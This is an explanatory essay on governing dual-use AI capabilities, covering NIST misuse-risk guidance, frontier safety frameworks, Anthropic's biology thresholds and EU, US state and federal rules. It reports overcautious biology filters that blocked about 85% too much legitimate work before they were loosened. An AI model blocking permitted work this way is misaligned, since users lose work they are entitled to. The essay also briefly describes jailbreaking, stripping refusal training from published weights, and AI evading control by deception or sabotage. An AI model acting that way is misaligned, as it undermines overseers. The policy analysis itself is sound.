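# Governing dual-use AI capabilities: risk assessment, thresholds and staged controls

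## What makes an AI capability dual-use, and how its risk is managed

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Finding software flaws is the clearest example. A company can repair a flaw once it knows about it, but a criminal can use the same flaw to break in. Both uses draw on the same skill, and the requests to the model are very often worded the same way. Help with laboratory biology is also dual-use, because much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know would also help someone who wanted to make a weapon.

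Governing such capabilities means deciding who may build and use them, under what conditions and on what evidence. AI companies, governments, standards bodies and academic researchers have proposed ways to do this, mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The proposals borrow a good deal from older fields that faced the same problem first.

### The idea before AI

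The term "dual-use" comes from arms control, where it describes civilian technology that also has military uses, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). Export law adopted this sense. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page, gives the example of an electronic component that could go into ordinary equipment or a missile. Exporters need a licence for such items. A paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2021), notes that the EU's controls also cover many harmless transfers, such as software for self-driving cars.

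Export officials found software that breaks into computers harder to control. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries now coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added tools for delivering and commanding "intrusion software" to their lists. When the US Commerce Department proposed adopting the new controls in May 2015, companies and civil-society groups objected in large numbers. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), a law firm's account of the episode, reports that many feared the broad wording would chill "white hat" research, which looks for vulnerabilities so that they can be fixed. *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) and a participant's account in The Hill both report that the members eventually clarified the text to protect vulnerability disclosure and incident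 response. The clarification took about four years and was needed because the drafters had described a tool, which does not distinguish attackers from defenders.

In biology the thing to control was mostly knowledge. The National Research Council committee thought it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict dangerous pathogens and techniques in the way that governments restrict fissile material, because the equipment and expertise were already all over the world. Nor did it think that anyone could draw the line between legitimate and forbidden research in advance, by category. Its report, which people in the field usually call the Fink Report, instead proposed that experts review individual experiments, and it named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that should trigger a review. These were experiments that would:

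- make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a disease agent resistance to useful drugs;
- make an agent more virulent;
- make it spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The National Academies committee proposed reviewing the listed experiments rather than banning them. Researchers would flag their own projects, a biosafety committee at their institution would weigh benefit against danger, and hard cases would go to a national advisory committee and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health. Journals would regulate publication themselves. The committee preferred review because even the most worrying experiments might help defenders, so banning them unexamined could weaken the defence against the same threat. It acknowledged that review would not stop a determined individual, and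 that American rules would give little protection if other countries did not adopt them.

AI policy has inherited the practice of using a list of worrying abilities to trigger closer review, along with a wider meaning of "dual-use". Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes the 2004 charter of the US biosecurity advisory board, which refers to research with a legitimate scientific purpose that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. This definition no longer requires a military use. The term's use is still unsettled, and Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 think-tank brief, found no international consensus on whether advanced AI counts as a dual-use technology. It also noted that the EU's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models.

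### A drug-discovery model turned around

An early AI case came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses machine learning to look for medicines. An arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how others might misuse its methods. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set their software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic, including a known type of nerve agent. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an account from a co-author's university, reports that nobody made any of the molecules. It also quotes the researchers as saying that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them. They later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's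 *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear raised by this exercise unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. The objection is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, knowledge and other models already allow. It has merit, since a list of candidate molecules is far from a weapon, and an attacker with a known agent to copy hardly needs a new one. The researchers would reply that many firms offer chemical synthesis with few checks, so a new agent might get past controls designed to detect known ones. The exercise did show how little work it took to reverse the purpose of a useful model, but it did not measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm compared with what they could do without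 it.

### What general-purpose models change

Urbina's team knew what their software was for. This is much less true of developers of general-purpose models, because of how they make them. Developers train a model by running it over an enormous quantity of text, code and other data and gradually adjusting the numbers inside it so that its outputs improve. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training on new data that adapts the model to a task or changes its behaviour. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API (a programming interface), or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

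Developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one. More data, computation and parameters tend to make a model better in general, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cautions in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that their relationship to any particular capability is uncertain. Developers therefore often discover what a model can do after training it, and users discover more after release.

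The same model may also be able to summarise a contract, repair a program and explain a laboratory procedure, and it is hard to remove one ability without damaging related ones. For example, a developer can leave dangerous biological data out of the training set, but NIST warns that the model may still generalise from the rest of biology, and that the omission may hinder legitimate researchers. A thief can copy the file containing a model's weights, and once a developer has published the weights, it can do almost nothing to recall them or stop others from changing them.

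Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to define such systems. A "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. Most importantly, it had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and evading human control by deception. The phrase "could be easily modified" matters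 because a model that refuses to help may comply after a little fine-tuning. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to make misuse harder.

A model's parameter count is easy to check, but "high levels of performance" is harder to judge. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their 2024 comments on the first draft of NIST's guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models of the required size, or about 120 without the narrowly specialised ones. They thought that few if any of these posed serious risks at the time. They also noted that specialised tools for biological design might be dangerous and still fall outside the definition. They suggested naming some clear inclusions, such as any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute (measured in training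 operations), and leaving the rest of the boundary somewhat vague.

### The steps of risk management

Organisations in most industries manage risk through the same steps. They identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how bad it would be, judge the result against some criterion, treat the risk, and monitor what happens. NIST's voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, adapts these steps to misuse and is still a draft. NIST issued the second version in January 2025 after comments from more than 70 experts. Comments on that version closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later action.

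Suppose a developer expects its next model to be good at finding software flaws, based on similar models already in use. The developer starts identifying risks before training by writing threat models, each describing who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. A ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service would use the same ability differently, so they need separate threat models. NIST advises identifying what currently limits the attacker and being specific about difficulty, since a common website flaw is much easier to find than a flaw in a hardened operating system.

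Analysis then estimates the size of the risk. For everyday cybercrime, NIST suggests starting from the harm that a type of attack already causes, the baseline *B*, and estimating how much the model would increase it. Suppose the model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack now takes 0.8 of the hours it used to, so the same hours yield 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If the damage grows in proportion, total harm rises to 1.25*B* and the marginal risk is 0.25*B*. The number of attacks doubles if the model automates half the work and rises tenfold if it automates 90%, so automating the last parts of the work adds far more attacks than automating the first.

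A model could also raise the share of attacks that succeed, or the number of people able to attempt one. If these effects are independent, they multiply. In a hypothetical example, if there were 1.5 times as many attackers, each making 1.25 times as many attempts with 1.2 times the success rate, the harm would be 2.25 times as great.

NIST acknowledges that this calculation is rough. Extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, or cheap attacks may draw in new criminals, which would raise it. The calculation also leaves out defenders, who may have the same model and may fix the flaws first. For rare disasters, the method is instead to multiply the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. Both numbers come largely from expert judgement and past cases.

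Some of the inputs come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in an area where misuse would be serious. In this example, the developer might give the model programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds.

The developer then needs a criterion, but there is little guidance on this beyond referring each organisation to its own tolerance for risk. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, want developers to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risk and to check them at every major decision to proceed. They cite NIST's more general AI framework, under which development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present until those risks can be managed. Schuett and colleagues advise against letting a release depend on whether an estimate falls below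 a risk threshold, a level of expected harm or probability of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. They would allow for capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. Their position seems stronger, given how uncertain the calculations above are, because a developer can be much more confident in a test of whether its model finds a certain class of flaw than in an estimate of the resulting crime.

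Risk treatment means applying safeguards. Training the flaw-finding model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because an attacker can pose as a programmer checking their own code, and a model that refuses the attacker will refuse the programmer too. NIST therefore suggests staged access, in which verified defenders get the model first and have time to find and fix flaws before wider release. The benefit depends on how much defenders fix in that time. Many organisations patch slowly, and much old software can no longer receive patches.

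Biological capabilities can be sorted somewhat more finely. NIST distinguishes three groups: abilities with many legitimate uses, such as synthesising scientific literature; high-impact abilities, such as laboratory assistance; and abilities with hardly any legitimate use, such as help with dispersing a harmful agent. A developer might require only an identity check for literature work and also ask for proof of an institutional affiliation for laboratory help, but would restrict the most harmful abilities very tightly.

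After releasing a model through an API, the developer can watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and tighten filters, though security research still looks much like attack preparation. If the weights are open, the developer can do little more than follow public reports and prepare better for the next model. The original estimate soon becomes outdated because users build new tools around the model and get more out of it than the evaluators did in a few weeks of testing. NIST recommends leaving a margin of safety for this reason, and revising the threat models as evidence of real misuse emerges.

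People who accept all these steps still disagree about who should carry them out and how far to rely on them. Some want developers to tie safeguards to capability thresholds, as several already promise to do in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Others want governments to set binding rules and test models before release. Defenders of open models want the law to target harmful uses rather than the models themselves. Some people expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever anyone decides and would focus on preparing society for them, while others think nobody should build certain capabilities at all. The choice among these views depends on whether tests can reveal a dangerous capability before release, where the thresholds should lie, and whether staged access and safeguards prevent misuse. It also depends on how soon a restricted capability becomes widely available anyway,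 whether developers will keep to their own rules, and whether governments can act in time.

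## The view that developers should tie safeguards to capability thresholds

A developer can promise in advance what it will do if an AI model gains a particular ability. Nobody can write precise safety rules for that ability yet, because nobody knows what form it will take or which safeguards will work by then. People who hold this view want every frontier developer to make such promises publicly, test its models often enough to notice when a promise applies, and hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready.

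Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment would apply once the model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, a threshold Karnofsky calls a tripwire. The developer would then have to ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to get hold of its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy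 the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared.

Karnofsky needs both halves of the commitment because refusal training fails in two ways. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that make it ignore its restrictions, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training altogether. A developer therefore could not keep this commitment and also publish the weights of a model past the tripwire.

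Much of this view's appeal is that people can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year will expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than running some tests. The sceptic's commitment is this small only if the threshold is in the right place, and Karnofsky accepts that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk.

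### The parts of a framework

Shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. It also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices that such policies might include. The first, "responsible capability scaling", already had most of the parts of a modern frontier safety framework. Its trigger points are called "risk thresholds", but the government wanted developers to link them to dangerous capabilities, so they work much like the capability thresholds discussed here.

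A framework begins with a risk area, such as biological weapons, and a threat model within it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known type of weapon, and the second concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new one. A model would have to supply ordinary competence to the first group and the expertise of a few world-class specialists to the second.

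The developer then sets a capability threshold for each threat model. The British paper recommends describing thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also recommends a lower buffer threshold that triggers action early. Karnofsky justifies the buffer by pointing out that most practical tests are easier than the real task, since developers won't run trials in which volunteers build a weapon. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the capability threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it, and the developer has to decide what to do while finding out.

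The next element is a schedule for evaluation. With each release, Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any covered by its published risk analyses, it must publish a new analysis without waiting for the next report.

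The required safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model and include refusal training, filters and monitoring. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. Karnofsky suggests testing deployment safeguards by red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to get dangerous help from the model and certifies the safeguards only if it cannot get that help.

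At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether all this is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the model adding little risk beyond what other developers' models already pose.

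The last part is what a developer does if the safeguards are not ready, and Anthropic's current policy is much weaker on this than Karnofsky's example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make a strong safety case. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, defined as those past the company's threshold for automating AI research. For biology, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections but does not say that it will stop if they fall short. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone,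 the least careful ones will set the pace.

### What three developers have promised

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's December 2023 framework and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as the Carnegie Endowment essay describes them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so their rows show how the approach began, not their current rules. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

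| Developer and version | Risk area | Threshold | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, security against weight theft |
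| Anthropic, July 2026 | New chemical and biological weapons | Model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Sabotage by misaligned AI systems | People rely heavily on systems that have sensitive access and some capacity for subterfuge | Public account of abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
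| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research, for now in AI only | Model can replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI probably doubles the pace of AI progress | Work on much stronger security, logging and analysis of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four tracked categories, including CBRN | "High" | No release until safeguards bring the score down to "medium"; protection of the weights |
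| OpenAI, December 2023 | The same four | "Critical" | No further development until safeguards bring the score down to "high" |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Several severe risks, including weapons advice | "Critical Capability Levels" | Security and deployment measures that the company chooses case by case; a hold or extra protocols if they are not ready |

OpenAI's 2023 text came closest to a pure if-then commitment, because each grade had a fixed consequence. Google DeepMind had named its thresholds but not yet matched safeguards to them, which it intended to do later. For every threshold, Anthropic now publishes both its own planned safeguards, which the table summarises, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For new biological weapons, for instance, it recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly "SL4", a high security level defined by the research organisation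 RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's policy has no separate catastrophic-risk threshold for cyberattacks, although finding software flaws is the clearest case of a dual-use capability. The company tests its models for cyber abilities and restricts them, but it does so separately from these thresholds, so the thresholds leave out a large part of what it controls.

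### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published earlier that month, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it had conservatively assumed earlier models did. This assumption acts as a buffer, allowing the company to apply the safeguards without first proving that the danger is real.

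For Opus 5.5, this meant keeping the protections that the company calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI models called classifiers screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, gathers intelligence on attackers, and maintains security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It judged that, with similar measures in place, the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in this category was low, "but still not negligible".

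CB-2 has been harder to judge. In its system card for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the threshold requires the model to substitute for the rare expert.

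In one test of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The company agreed with its outside partner that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. It still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. None of the experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

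Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from its system card. The 32 participants each worked for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, and 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

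The low feasibility scores are the best support for that conclusion, since a plan that experts consider unworkable does not replace an expert. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have produced the opposite one, and doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in advance. His question is reasonable, because the British paper's standard is that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has reached a threshold, and they can hardly do that if nobody has said which results would count. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous decision, found that that decision also depended mostly on people's experience of the model's failures in red teaming. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive, so it asks for a strong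 overall argument instead.

Because of the November finding, the policy required Anthropic to meet only the CB-1 duties. Had Mythos 5.2 crossed CB-2, the company would have had to extend its protections to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. It had already put much of the wider protection in place voluntarily. Since Mythos 5 it had applied expanded safeguards that restrict dual-use research biology, and it released Opus 5.5 with them too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work must apply to a verification programme to use Mythos.

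The formal finding therefore mainly determined whether the wider restrictions were required or voluntary. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* notes the same gap between threshold and action in Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5, and proposes intermediate levels with triggers set before the results come in. This would suit the if-then approach better than the present arrangement, in which the company takes sensible precautions in the grey area but outsiders cannot predict them.

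### Why holders prefer this to fixed law

Speed is the most obvious reason. The Wassenaar members took about four years to repair a badly worded control on intrusion software, whereas Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. AI companies release products early and improve them through use. In a second essay, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that risk management may have to work the same way to keep up. If developers waited for a mature science of evaluation before making any commitments, none would cover the models built in the meantime.

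Some early rules have turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. After a year of trying, Anthropic reported that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, and it dropped the number. It also found that testing every three months led to rushed work, so it changed the interval to six months. If a legislature had put these figures into law, developers might have spent years complying with them to no purpose. But a company can also drop a rule just as quickly because it is inconvenient.

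Developers also know things about their models that legislators do not. They have each model months before anyone else, can test versions of it without safeguards, and employ the people who understand how to get the most out of it. A regulator could acquire some of this knowledge, but at present much of it would have to come from the companies.

Capability thresholds can also be more proportionate than a rule for all large models, which burdens many harmless ones, because they add safeguards only when tests suggest that a model might be dangerous. The UK government used this argument in 2023, when it aimed its menu of safety practices at a very small number of companies and said that safety policies should be proportionate and follow capabilities. Developers can also adjust the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut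 the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too much legitimate work, but kept the restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filters were far too broad, so thresholds do not guarantee proportionate safeguards, although Anthropic was able to correct the error without anyone's permission.

When Karnofsky wrote his first essay, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks. The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies from several regions, including China and the Middle East, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation,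 and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep it below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and let companies choose their own thresholds, so they spread the if-then format more than any particular safety standard.

Many people who hold this view see voluntary commitments as a first step toward regulation. Karnofsky hopes that companies will test and refine the commitments until regulators can enforce them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that frontier safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic now writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

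## The view that governments should set binding rules and test models before release

Anthropic softened its promise to pause because it expected less careful developers to carry on regardless. People who want regulation share that worry but conclude that a law is needed, since it can stop every developer at the same point. They accept most of what is in a frontier safety framework, but object that the developer writes it, judges whether its own model has reached a threshold, and can change the framework when it becomes expensive to follow. They want a public authority to set the minimum standard and someone other than the developer to test each frontier model before release, with real consequences if the model fails.

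Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued for this view at length in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

### Three problems and a missing incentive

Anderljung and colleagues begin with the problem that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve on average, but not which skills it will gain. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer supports this point.

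Deployed models are also hard to make safe, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and a fix that works on the day of release may fail a month later. Finally, abilities spread through theft, published weights or copied methods. A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so many more people can misuse one than could have built it. After release, a regulator may have to deal with everyone who holds a copy rather than a handful of companies.

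A government's tests can miss a model's unpredictable abilities, just as a company's can. Anderljung and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep watching for new abilities after release and revise their safeguards when they find one, rather than rely on a single test at release.

A separate argument concerns incentives, and it would hold even if developers understood their models perfectly. Suppose a company expects to earn $3 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of enabling a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion. But if the company has $100 billion in assets, it can pay at most that much in damages, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and releasing the model looks profitable. The public bears the other $4 billion of expected harm. In general, a court can make a company pay for harm only up to the point of bankruptcy, so liability alone gives the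 company too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

The company also does not receive all the benefits its model creates. In this example, release would still be worthwhile for society if users gained more than $2 billion beyond what they paid. The argument therefore shows that someone without the company's financial interest should weigh the risk, but not that the model should stay unreleased.

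*Frontier AI Regulation* proposes three things governments would need: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing (such as registration, reporting duties and whistleblower protection), and ways to make developers comply. Enforcement could range from fines to requiring a licence before a developer deploys a model, or even before it trains one. Licences are normal in aviation, banking and drug manufacture. The paper does not recommend them outright for AI, and it warns that badly designed rules could slow useful work and favour established companies.

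### What binding law already requires

In late 2026 the most demanding law in force is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

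The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework and to examine four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the European market, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

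The EU requires developers to have something close to a frontier safety framework, but it does not require a licence. The developer runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. The Commission can then demand information, run its own evaluation and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the senator's office, traces the bill to recommendations from an expert working group that Governor Newsom had convened. It describes the main duties as publishing safety protocols, reporting the most critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Large developers must follow the framework they publish, which makes the voluntary promises in it enforceable. But developers still choose their own thresholds, so a company that promises little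 complies with the law if it keeps those promises.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text closely follows California's. It drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Neither state requires developers to get permission or pass an outside test before releasing a model.

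| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
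| California SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same size of model and company as in California | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

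A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. For a company of that size, the California law works mainly through publicity and the threat of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such requirements stop short of government testing before release. China comes closer because its 2023 rules on generative AI require many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment before launch. But these assessments mostly check for forbidden content and have little to do with weapons or hacking. In November 2026 China announced a plan for safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could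 reach much further.

### Three bills in the US Congress

Three US federal bills now propose binding rules for advanced AI models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his office's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. In the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

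| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Approval before release | Required for advanced models | No general licence, but models must meet government safety standards | Not required |
| Who may block a model | The government, which can withhold approval | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
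| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | None | The regulator may set them | None |
| Support | Democratic sponsor | Two Democrats and one Republican | Democratic sponsor; the July version was bipartisan |

MONITOR is the only one of the three that makes a licence the normal route to market. Before introducing it, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors within the company. Hashim and colleagues point out that the licence would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

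FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July version. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could inspect unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

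The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a fresh finding. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and breaching the reporting and verification duties could cost $1 million per day. A single breach of those duties lasting a month would cost about $30 million, far more than under California's law.

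Verifiers would judge these largest developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit large risks. A model with a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $20 billion, and would pass if the verifier believed it would bring $30 billion in benefits. The people who might be killed would not necessarily be the people who benefit. A fixed limit on acceptable risk would rule out such trade-offs, though the verifier would still have to estimate probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

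The SAFE AI bill would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also limit how fast a developer's model capabilities grow, limit the inputs to its research, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research. The bill addresses the pace of development more directly than any earlier bill did.

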